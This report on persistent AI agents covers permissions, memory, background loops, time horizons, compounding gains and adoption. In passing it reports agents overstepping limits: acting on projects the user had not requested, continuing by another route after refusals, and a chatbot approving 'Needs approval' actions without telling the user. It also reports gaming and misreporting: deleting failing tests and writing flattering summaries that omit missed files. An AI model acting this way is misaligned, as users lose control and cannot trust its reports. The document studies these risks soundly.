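The scope of a permission can't capture everything the user wants. In a study by Salerno and colleagues, one participant gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permission allowed but the user hadn't requested. Another participant refused several of the agent's requests, then saw it continue by a different route and didn't know whether it was still respecting the limits. The researchers recommend that products let users distinguish refusing one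 action from ruling out a whole approach.

Memory can also make these limits unclear. If the invoice agent stores a note that the clerk always approves emails about credit notes, the agent may later treat that note as permission. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on persistent agents, cites work in which routine interactions gradually made an agent less likely to ask for confirmation. The survey proposes that a stored record should influence an action only while a current permission covers it.

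### Why permissions seldom get narrower

Anthropic reports how many users have created standing rules but not how many have later removed them. Probably few have, partly because the software may not let them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allow changes only between sessions.

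Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These were generally better at letting users change their settings, but had some gaps. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but old sessions still had it when reopened. In the Claude chatbot, a model sometimes approved actions marked "Needs approval" without telling the user, and the actions went ahead.

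Researchers have paid little attention to who or what authorizes stored information to influence an action. Only 72 of the 435 works in the *Always-On Agents* survey deal with this, the least studied of the six properties that the survey tracks.

Users often can't see what they have allowed. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed wanted a permanent place to look up which permissions were active, and 56% of their survey respondents wanted finer control over permissions or resources. The clerk who clicked "Always allow" in March may not remember it in June, and she has no reason to check if the agent never asks again.

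Even a user who remembers granting a permission has little incentive to narrow it. Narrowing it brings back the annoying prompt that the permission removed, in return for a smaller chance of a problem that may never occur. Claude Code's auto mode ignores users' broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python program, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

A company also loses the ability to do the work itself. If the clerk hasn't booked a domestic invoice for a year, she may need time to relearn the job before she can take it back. Taking work back could be much harder for a whole institution.

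An expiry date helps because the permission ends unless someone renews it. But the clerk may start approving renewals without reading them, so each request should show her what the agent has done with the permission. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to approve several risky types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. For the clerk, the equivalent would be a list of the emails the agent had sent since March, with any complaints from suppliers.

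## Background loops: work done while people are away

A background loop consists of runs that timers or events start without a person's prompt. With standing permission to email suppliers about missing credit notes, for example, the invoice agent no longer has to wait for the clerk at two in the morning. It can finish the job, stop, and start again the next night.

### One night's run

At the start of November, a run of the monthly statement check could go like this (invented):

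1. At 2:00 a stored timer fires and writes an event to the inbox: "check October statements."
2. The inbox, usually a database table, stores the event with a status and an ID. If the same event arrives twice, the inbox can discard the second copy.
3. A worker program picks up the event, marks it as in progress and wakes the agent.
4. The harness loads the agent's instructions, its notes on suppliers, the statement-check skill and the list of statements that have arrived.
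5. The agent compares each statement with the company's bookings. The harness saves a checkpoint after every supplier.
6. An ordinary program checks the result. For each supplier, the differences the agent lists must add up to the difference between the two balances. If they don't, the agent looks again.
7. The agent emails two suppliers about missing credit notes, puts a summary in the outbox and saves a note. The worker marks the event as done.
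8. Three statements haven't arrived yet, so the agent sets a timer for Thursday and goes back to sleep.

After a crash or a software update, the checkpoints in step 5 let the agent resume at the fortieth supplier instead of the first. For work that takes hours or days, Cloudflare recommends that the agent start the job, go to sleep and wake when the result is ready.

### How an agent differs from a scheduled script

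Offices have run programs overnight for decades, and an ordinary script could do most of the statement check more cheaply. The agent is more useful when something unexpected happens. Suppose a supplier changes its accounting software, and its statements now show credits in a separate column. A script written for the old layout stops with an error, which the clerk finds in the morning. The agent can read the error, open the file, work out the new layout and run the check again. It can also save the new layout in the skill's reference file for later runs.

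But the agent may guess wrong. If it mistakes the credits for charges, it could ask the supplier about an invoice that doesn't exist. The clerk would find this error harder to notice than a stopped script, because the agent's report looks finished. The company can limit this risk by letting the script do the routine work and running the agent only when the script fails.

### Timers, events and the Ralph loop

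A timed check runs at set intervals, whether or not anything has happened. In an example from Cloudflare, a project-management agent checks deadlines at nine every morning and updates task statuses every half hour. Timed checks are good for catching things that failed to happen. A credit note that never arrives doesn't produce an event, so only a timed check will find that it's missing.

An event trigger starts a run when something arrives, such as an email, a message from another program or a request from another agent. The agent can respond within seconds and is idle between events. Some programs resend a message if they don't get a reply in time. Cloudflare therefore lets developers attach a key to each job, so a repeated message doesn't make the agent book the same invoice twice.

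In a third form, the agent keeps working until a test passes. The best-known version is the Ralph loop, named after the *Simpsons* character Ralph Wiggum and popularized by Geoffrey Huntley and Ryan Carson. Osmani describes a short script that picks the next unfinished task from a list, gives it to the agent with any saved notes, and runs the tests when the agent stops. The script then adds a line to a progress file, marks the task as done, failed or blocked, and repeats the process. The agent starts each round with no memory of the previous one beyond what the files contain.

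The loop relies on tests because a model's own report that it has finished is too often wrong. It works best when the right answer is easy to check. Osmani reports that Claude Opus 4.6 built a program for cosmological calculations over a few days, in a setup that used a similar loop. The program's results agreed with those of an established one to within 1%.

A test can also pass for the wrong reason. Coding agents sometimes delete the tests they fail, and Anthropic's instructions for one of its harnesses forbid removing or editing tests. An invoice agent could similarly book an unexplained difference to "miscellaneous" to make a statement balance. If a task has no solution, the loop continues until something stops it. Osmani warns that an agent without a spending limit can use up a week's budget in an afternoon.

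### Why sleep is cheap

A sleeping agent is little more than rows in a database. It makes no calls to a model, so it uses no tokens, and on a suitable host it uses no processor time. Cloudflare gives the example of 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time. If each had its own server, the owner would pay for 10,000 servers around the clock, but with a host that wakes agents only when they have something to do, about 100 are active at any moment.

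Waking an agent costs money even when there is nothing to do, because each run loads the agent's instructions and notes and calls the model. An agent that checks for work every half hour runs 336 times a week. If there is work to do in only 20 of those runs, the company pays for 316 that accomplish nothing, which is a good reason to use an event trigger where one exists.

### More hours and more chances to fail

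A full-time clerk works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. An agent that ran continuously would have 4.2 times as many working hours, and ten copies of it would have 42 times as many. These are upper limits. The invoice agent, for example, can't book invoices that haven't arrived, and suppliers don't answer email at night. But an agent that searches for a faster program, as in the replay experiments, could use nearly every hour.

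Long stretches of work also give errors more chances to occur. Suppose a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single failure ruins the job. The probability that the whole job succeeds is then:

P = pⁿ

A job with 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

Checks and retries can change this a great deal. Let d be the share of failed steps that a check detects, and let the agent retry each of those steps once with the same chance of success. The success rate per step becomes:

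p′ = p + (1 − p) · d · p

If p is 99% and the check detects 90% of failures, p′ is about 99.9%, and the job's success rate rises from 37% to 90%. A fairly good check with one retry therefore helps as much as cutting the model's error rate tenfold.

This assumes that a retry has an independent chance of success, but some failures have a cause that doesn't go away. An agent with no note about pallets will probably book them to production again when it retries. If half of the failures are like this, the same check and retry raise the job's success rate only to about 57%. Early errors can also cause later ones, as when an agent recorded the wrong unit in one session and relied on it in the next.

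The simple formula can also be too pessimistic, because many jobs consist of separate parts. If the agent makes a mistake with one supplier's statement, the other 59 checks are still good.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how difficult a task AI agents can complete. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

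p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months.

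METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and that agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 27 hours. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that a Claude Sonnet model had written code on its own for more than 30 hours, while METR's estimate of the horizon for the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 was under five hours.

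Suppose the oven maker gives an agent a 27-hour programming job on Friday evening. On Monday, there is about an even chance that the result is right. If the company has a reliable test, a failure wastes only some tokens and a weekend. Without one, someone has to go through the work to find out whether it is right. METR (2026) notes that tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to check need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating.

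It is unknown how long a task agents can complete at such high success rates. If failures struck at a constant rate per hour of human work, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. But the rate isn't constant, and METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths.

Running the agent again helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks of about that length. It always solved roughly a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retries could help only with that last group.

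Time horizons for individual models are also uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

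Time horizons vary even more between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models saw the screen poorly. Progress on judgment is also harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

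Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. In data from inside two AI companies, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from the models' general benchmark scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

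Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the code, while a company's own engineers know it well and may finish the same task up to ten times faster. Even if this explains a full factor of ten, a gap of three or four times remains, which could plausibly be due to real work being messier, as Naam suggests. A persistent agent may close some of the gap on familiar work, since its notes supply knowledge that a newcomer lacks. METR's tasks are self-contained, so they don't measure this effect.

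### How much agents run at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes some of the most detailed figures on agents' running time, drawn from its own researchers' use of coding agents. In mid-August 2026, agents did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labor, according to an OpenAI report (2026). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article about the company's November update, gives a later figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5.

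eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that these numbers add up the hours of agents running at the same time. A researcher could reach 5.7 agent-workdays by running six agents during office hours and none at night. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16. Running agents in parallel may therefore account for most of the increase, and the totals don't show how much of the work ran on schedules or overnight.

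Costs have risen quickly too. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The top tenth by usage reached at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay these prices itself, and few companies that do could justify spending this much.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own, which is the closest these figures come to a failure rate for unattended work. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work:

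| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models and serving them to users | 25% |

Monitoring a training run is a lot like a timed check, because the agent looks at some numbers at intervals and reports anything unusual. Agents do best at this task, which is encouraging for background loops, though they still fail about one time in five.

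These percentages may understate how fast the agents are improving, because researchers may assign harder tasks as the models get better. They may also overstate how well agents would do in ordinary offices, where staff know less about the models and can't test most results by running a program. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

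### What changes when nobody is there

When the clerk is at her desk, she can correct the agent's first pallet invoice before it drafts the next. But she is away for 64 hours between five o'clock on Friday and nine on Monday. If the agent drafts 200 invoices a night and one in forty is for pallets, it can make the same mistake 15 times over those three nights. The agent learns one new rule from her correction on Monday, as it would have after the first mistake, but she also has to find and fix the other 14 drafts.

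Longer hours therefore increase the agent's output more than its learning. The agent has 4.2 times as many working hours, but the clerk still works 40 hours a week and may have less time for each correction. How far this limits an agent's growth depends on how much review people can do. A test that runs at night can replace some of her corrections, which is another reason background loops suit programming better than supplier emails.

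Mistakes are also harder to undo when people are away, since an email the agent sends on Saturday may have annoyed a supplier by Monday. If an automated permission check requires the clerk's approval at night, the agent has to wait or find something else to do.

A request for approval can go out of date while the agent waits for an answer. Suppose the agent asks at 2:10 for permission to dispute a charge, the supplier corrects the charge at 8:00, and the clerk approves the request at 9:00. The agent should check the facts again before it sends anything. Osmani lists outdated requests among the common problems with approval steps, along with requests that get buried among other notifications.

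Over many runs, the task can drift as the harness summarizes its own earlier summaries. "Ask suppliers about credit notes they have promised" might become "ask suppliers for credit notes", and the agent could start requesting credits that nobody had offered. A clerk who saw the first such email would notice the mistake at once, but overnight it may be one of thirty sent before anyone checks.

The clerk also learns what the agent did overnight mainly from what it puts in the outbox. She needs a short summary because, as Osmani notes, auditing 24 hours of an agent's work takes a lot of human time. But the agent writes the summary, and models tend to judge their own work too favorably. The agent might report that it has checked the October statements without mentioning the one file it couldn't open.

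The full log would show the missing file, but only if someone thought to look. An ordinary program can count the statements that arrived, the statements the agent checked and the emails it sent, and print the totals above the agent's summary. If 57 statements arrived and the agent checked 56, the clerk will know to ask about the one it missed.

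## When the gains compound and when they level off

Memory, skills, standing permissions and background runs could each make the invoice agent more useful on their own. For its gains to compound, improvements in one have to lead to improvements in the others. In the proposed cycle, better memory and skills reduce errors, fewer errors lead to wider permissions, wider permissions allow more unattended runs, and those runs produce more traces for the agent to learn from.

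| Link | What must hold | How it could fail at the oven maker |
|---|---|---|
| Better memory and skills bring fewer errors | Similar work comes back, and the agent finds and uses the right lesson | The next invoice comes from a new supplier with its own habits |
| Fewer errors bring wider permission | Someone notices the improvement and is free to act on it | The auditor insists that a person approve every booking |
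| Wider permission brings more unattended runs | There is more work to do, and it is worth the cost | The agent already handles every invoice that arrives |
| More runs bring more useful lessons | The runs contain something new, and a person or a test shows what was right | The clerk approves without reading |

If one link breaks, the compounding stops but the other gains remain. For example, if the auditor insists on approvals, the company still gets better drafts.

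### A small model

A simple model shows how strong the links have to be. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from a real agent. Let K be the agent's stock of useful lessons. Each run adds a lessons on average, and a share d of the stock goes stale each week. The agent makes R₀ runs a week when it has no lessons, and each lesson raises that number by a fraction b:

R = R₀(1 + bK)

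dK/dt = aR₀ + (abR₀ − d)K

Here dK/dt is the weekly change in the stock. The first three links, from a lesson to extra runs, are combined in b, and a represents the last link.

Suppose R₀ is 100, a is 0.1 and d is 0.05. The agent then learns about ten lessons in its first week, and a lesson stays useful for 20 weeks on average. Starting from an empty store, the stock grows like this:

| Time | b = 0 | b = 0.004 | b = 0.006 |
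|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 96 | 122 | 139 |
| 1 year | 185 | 405 | 682 |
| 2 years | 199 | 647 | 1,829 |
| 5 years | 200 | 926 | 12,464 |
| In the long run | 200 | 1,000 | No limit |

When b is zero, lessons improve the agent's work but don't bring it more work, so it keeps learning ten lessons a week. Once it has 200 lessons, ten go stale each week, so the total stops growing.

With b at 0.004, each lesson brings 0.4 extra runs a week, which produce 0.04 new lessons a week. Over its 20 useful weeks, a lesson therefore leads to 0.8 new ones. Those lead to 0.64 more, and so on, until the total reaches five times the original. The stock levels off at 1,000 lessons and the agent makes 500 runs a week. Earlier gains speed up later ones here, but not enough to keep the growth going.

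With b at 0.006, each lesson leads to 1.2 new ones before it goes stale, so the stock of lessons keeps growing. The growth rate approaches 1% a week, which doubles the stock about every 70 weeks until something outside the model stops it. After five years the agent would be making more than 7,500 runs a week, but a company with sixty suppliers doesn't receive that many invoices.

The stock keeps growing only if abR₀ is at least as large as d, so keeping lessons fresh matters as much as winning more work. With b at 0.004, cutting the share of lessons that goes stale from 5% to 3% a week would also produce growth approaching 1% a week. Tests by Zhu and colleagues suggest that this share depends heavily on how the memory works.

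The first row of the table shows how early evidence can mislead. After three months, the agent whose gains will compound has only 17 more lessons than the one that will level off at 1,000, so a company could hardly tell them apart from its records.

### Why a and b tend to fall

The model keeps a, b and d constant, but a and b will probably fall as the stock grows, partly because new tasks become scarce. After a year with the same sixty suppliers, the agent learns nothing new from most invoices. It learns mainly when something changes, such as a supplier's layout or an accounting rule, and many of its new lessons replace ones that the change made outdated.

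Later lessons also tend to be worth less. A freight rule for the largest supplier saves the clerk time every week, while a rule for a supplier that bills twice a year saves almost none. A larger memory can also make an agent succeed less often. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compares several ways of deciding what to keep and finds that success doesn't rise steadily with memory size. Its own selective method did best with a memory of moderate size.

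Poor feedback can fill the store without adding to K, which counts only useful lessons. In *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026), the agent's memory grew substantially, but its results improved by only 4.6 percentage points with free-form notes and 2.8 with a store that also held code. In a separate test, giving the agent information about the structure of the particular character it had to draw improved its results by 24.4 points. The agent could use good lessons but had not managed to write equally good ones from its own experience.

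Experience seems to help more when the agent stays on one task. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour attempts with nothing carried over. The continuous run stayed ahead of the best separate attempt. The researchers fitted its progress with a curve that is S-shaped against the logarithm of time, so it eventually flattens. The experiment shows only that experience helps with the task that produced it.

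### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, an unusually long record of how gains from AI build up in real work. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it means accepting it.) By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

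Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI tools, and then kept rising. In one analysis, it reached 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and 2 times after nine. The researchers prefer a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times by April 2026, because it removes the effect of company-wide changes.

This looks like the circle, but the study doesn't show what improved. It measures use by the number of lines each developer had written with AI, and it has no data on stored notes or skills. Developers may have become better at giving instructions. Three stronger models also came out during the study, and the researchers couldn't separate their effect from that of growing use. When they tested a made-up release date in a month without a new model, it appeared to have as much effect as the real ones. Productive developers also build up AI-written lines faster, so their productivity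 may partly be a cause of their higher use.

The cautious estimate comes from an equation that relates output to the logarithm of accumulated lines, which builds in diminishing returns. By that estimate, a developer who doubles the accumulated total submits only about 1.7% more pull requests. Because the researchers assumed this shape, the result doesn't prove that the gains flatten, but it also isn't evidence of compounding in the model's sense.

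Costs grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level, so spending per pull request increased more than tenfold. Part of that increase came from a switch from Cursor, another tool, whose cost the figures leave out. The cost is still small compared with a developer's salary, so it probably didn't limit this company's gains. An agent that books invoices saves less per run, so cost would limit its gains sooner.

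### The review limit

The company ran short of human reviewers. Its total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Written review comments matter most for learning, because an agent learns more from them than from silent approvals. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The company produced far more code without a matching increase in written corrections.

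To add this limit to the model, suppose the clerk can check at most 150 runs a week and the agent learns only from runs she has checked. Even with b at 0.006, the stock now levels off at 300 lessons, because the 150 checked runs add 15 lessons a week and 15 of the 300 go stale each week. By then the agent makes 280 runs a week, and nobody checks 130 of them.

A company can get around the limit with tests and automated reviewers. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes, and no unusually high number of bug fixes soon after AI-written code. This is some evidence that code quality didn't suddenly drop, although these measures can miss problems that take months to appear. An automated reviewer can only correct errors it has the information to detect. It may detect that an invoice doesn't add up, but it can't check where this company books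 its pallets unless someone has given it that information.

Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests from 224 organizations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and that share barely changed from early 2024 onward. For pull requests with such signs, the review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests the difference comes mainly from a few people who submit many pull requests.

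### From code to finished software

Review is only one of the stages between writing code and a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier.

Developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They submitted about 150% more pull requests and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage.

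They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. At zero, a release would always require the same proportions of code and human effort. At a value well above one, plentiful code could replace most of the effort. If the elasticity is below one, even unlimited free code raises output only up to a ceiling. In a standard production function with two inputs, the ceiling is:

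maximum output / original output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of total cost that originally went to writing code, and σ is the elasticity. If coding was half the cost and σ is 0.25, free code raises output by at most 26%, provided the amount of human effort stays the same.

The same problem could affect the fourth link of the circle. An agent can learn from tests whether its code works, but it learns whether customers want a feature only after a release. That feedback would grow with the number of releases, not commits. It may grow even more slowly than releases, because it depends on people using the new apps. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months.

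The comparison wasn't randomized, and it covers only public projects. Companies' internal software may go through fewer stages between a change and its use. The invoice agent's bookings go through even fewer, since they take effect once the clerk approves them.

### Whether the agent or the user has improved

An agent can appear to improve because its user has learned to give better instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines the user's contribution in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated how much the user knew about the task. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

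The study compares sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value. Novices reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions. Users with at least intermediate knowledge did so in 28% to 33%. The agent typically took 12 actions in response to an expert's instruction and 5 in response to a novice's. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

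Some of an expert's advantage consists of facts that a memory store could hold, such as the clerk's rules about freight and pallets. If the agent had these rules, a new clerk might do nearly as well as an experienced one. Anthropic didn't test this. The ratings of expertise and success also come from the same transcripts, so a user may have looked more knowledgeable because the session went well. And the study leaves out non-interactive runs, where no expert is present to help.

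People also seem to get better at using AI with time. In a study of one million conversations from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newer users, after adjusting for the task, the model and the country. Some of this gap may exist because people who got poor results had already left. The experienced users were also less likely to hand over a whole task and more likely to work through it with the model step by step. The study covered chatbot use, not delegation to a persistent agent, but it gives a reason to doubt that better results always lead people to delegate more.

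### Agents followed over several months

Very few studies follow a deployed agent long enough to observe the whole cycle through which gains compound. The closest is *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an OpenAI account of a team that spent five months building an internal product in which the coding agent Codex wrote every line.

All four links appear in this account. When Codex failed, the engineers worked out which tool, document or check was missing and had Codex add it. They turned review comments into written rules and automatic tests. They handed most reviews to other agents, and single runs regularly lasted more than six hours, often overnight. Three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests this way, and throughput rose as the team grew to seven.

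Much of the feedback loop depended on people on the team, who diagnosed the failures and decided which rules to write down. When they couldn't test the product fast enough, they built tools that let Codex run the app and check its own changes. Codex also copied poor code from its earlier work, and the team spent every Friday cleaning it up until background runs took over most of the cleanup. OpenAI released newer models during those months, and there was no comparison team, so nobody can say how much of the progress came from stored rules. Lopopolo warns against expecting the same results elsewhere without a similar investment.

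*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) describes 115 days with an agent that helped one medical researcher with papers, teaching and software. By the end, the agent had 502 memory-related files and 57 skill files, and the researcher was delegating a wider range of work. But the records don't show that the agent needed less human input. Alzahrani concludes that the agent expanded what one person could do, but doesn't claim that it replaced labor. The case has no comparison group, and Alzahrani designed the system, used it and analyzed the results.

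*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) covers eight months of work by a coding agent on one research project. The harness extracted 340 possible lessons (154 decisions and 186 failed approaches) from the agent's sessions. Only 106 of them, about 31%, survived review, so counting stored traces would greatly overstate what the agent had learned. Early in the project, the agent proposed building a component that already existed in three consecutive sessions, even though the component's design documents were in the model's input each time.

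The memory software became much more reliable. Of 85 recorded failures, 84 came in the first three weeks after detailed monitoring began. But Helwig kept control of all approvals for the whole eight months, so the greater reliability didn't lead to any approvals being delegated. The study doesn't measure whether the work got faster.

### Which links researchers have measured

The link from better memory to better work has the strongest evidence. In addition to the benchmark gains for memory and skills, GitHub (2026) compared its Copilot agents with and without memory in developers' everyday work. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. For the code review agent, memory raised the share of comments with positive feedback only from 75% to 77%.

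GitHub's design also addresses stale memories. Each memory cites the lines of code that support it, and the agent checks those lines before relying on it. When the engineers planted false memories, the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the entries. But GitHub reports only one average difference for each agent, not whether the benefit grew as memories built up, as it would if the gains compounded.

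An agent with stored skills may do better for reasons other than those skills. Lin and colleagues tested this in their trading benchmark by switching off the stored skills at test time. SkillBoost's score fell by 1.24 points, so its skills were helping. SkillOpt's score hardly changed, although on similar episodes it had beaten the agent that stored nothing.

The link from fewer errors to wider permission is still mostly an assumption. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without manual approval more often, but no study cited here connects this to a measured fall in errors. Tired reviewers may also grant wider permission to an agent that hasn't improved. In the model, this would add runs but no useful lessons.

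Wider permission leads to more runs almost by definition if work is waiting for approval. The size of the effect is unknown because published counts of agent activity mix unattended runs with runs that people started and supervised. Helwig's rejected entries and the flat number of review comments at He and colleagues' company both suggest that useful lessons grow more slowly than activity.

No study has estimated b, the number that ties a lesson to extra runs. The oven maker could collect some of the evidence itself by saving a copy of the agent's memory every quarter, then running all the copies with the same base model on the same hundred new invoices. That would show how much the stored lessons help and whether later ones help less. To learn whether the improvement also brought the agent more work, the company would need to record each permission it grants and why.

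## How this differs from the spread of ordinary software

Suppose the oven maker has used the same accounting system for ten years. In that time the vendor has added electronic invoices and new tax forms, which every customer got at about the same time. A competitor that signed up last week got all of these features on the first day, so the oven maker's ten years give it no lead in the software itself. But a competitor that buys the same invoice agent today doesn't get the oven maker's note about pallets.

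### How ordinary software spreads

The share of businesses that use a new product usually follows an S-shaped curve. Few businesses try it at first, adoption speeds up as others see it working, and it slows when most of those who want the product have it. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here A(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted the product by time t, r sets the speed of adoption, and m is the date when half of them have adopted it.

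US businesses are still on the lower part of this curve for AI in general. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by employment raises the share to 32%, because large firms use AI more. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share between 17% and 20% from December to early May. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) cites Goldman Sachs figures showing that the share had reached 25% by December 2026. UA.News' *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис* reports that the share is above 60% in computing and publishing.

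The share of businesses using AI rose from 18% to 25% in about 11 months. If that growth follows a logistic curve and every business eventually adopts AI, the share will reach just under 30% in another six months and 50% in about two and a half years. Businesses' own plans are close to this, with 28.2% expecting to use AI within six months. Such plans used to be too optimistic. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%, according to a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. By late 2025, their expectations were about right.

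Older figures aren't comparable with these because in November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The survey also counts a company that writes job advertisements with a chatbot the same as one whose agent records invoices overnight, so it doesn't show how many businesses have persistent agents.

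Buying software is often quick, but changing the work around it can take years. The oven maker could have received invoices electronically for a long time while its clerk still printed them for the managing director to sign.

### Why one technology can win

Some earlier technologies also improved with use. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that when two competing technologies each become more valuable as more people adopt them, chance events can lock an economy into one of them, even if it isn't the better one.

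Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, explains the model with some simple payoffs. Half of the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B. At the start, a buyer's preferred technology is worth 10 and the other is worth 8, and each technology gains 0.1 with every adopter. A buyer who prefers B will therefore choose A if:

8 + 0.1 · n(A) > 10 + 0.1 · n(B)

Once either technology, A or B, has over 20 more adopters than the other, everyone chooses it from then on. Buyers arrive in random order, so the lead moves up and down like the score in a series of coin tosses, and sooner or later it passes 20.

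The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose every buyer values A at 10 plus 0.1 per adopter, and B at 4 plus 0.3 per adopter. B would be worth more if both had over 30 adopters, but nobody has adopted B yet, so each new buyer chooses A. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that B's owner could sell it below cost until it caught up. Puffert replies that buyers and sellers often can't tell in time which technology will turn out better.

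Lock-in isn't inevitable even when technologies improve with use. Arthur (1983) notes in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the work, that two competing technologies can share the market if the gains from learning run out.

Arthur's model helps explain how Muse or dots might win the market for agents, but it doesn't give early buyers an advantage over late ones. In the 1983 version, buyers keep the version they bought, so the hundredth buyer gets a better product than the first. With central updates, both get the same product. Early buyers gain an advantage only if some of the improvement isn't passed on to later buyers.

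### What changes with a persistent agent

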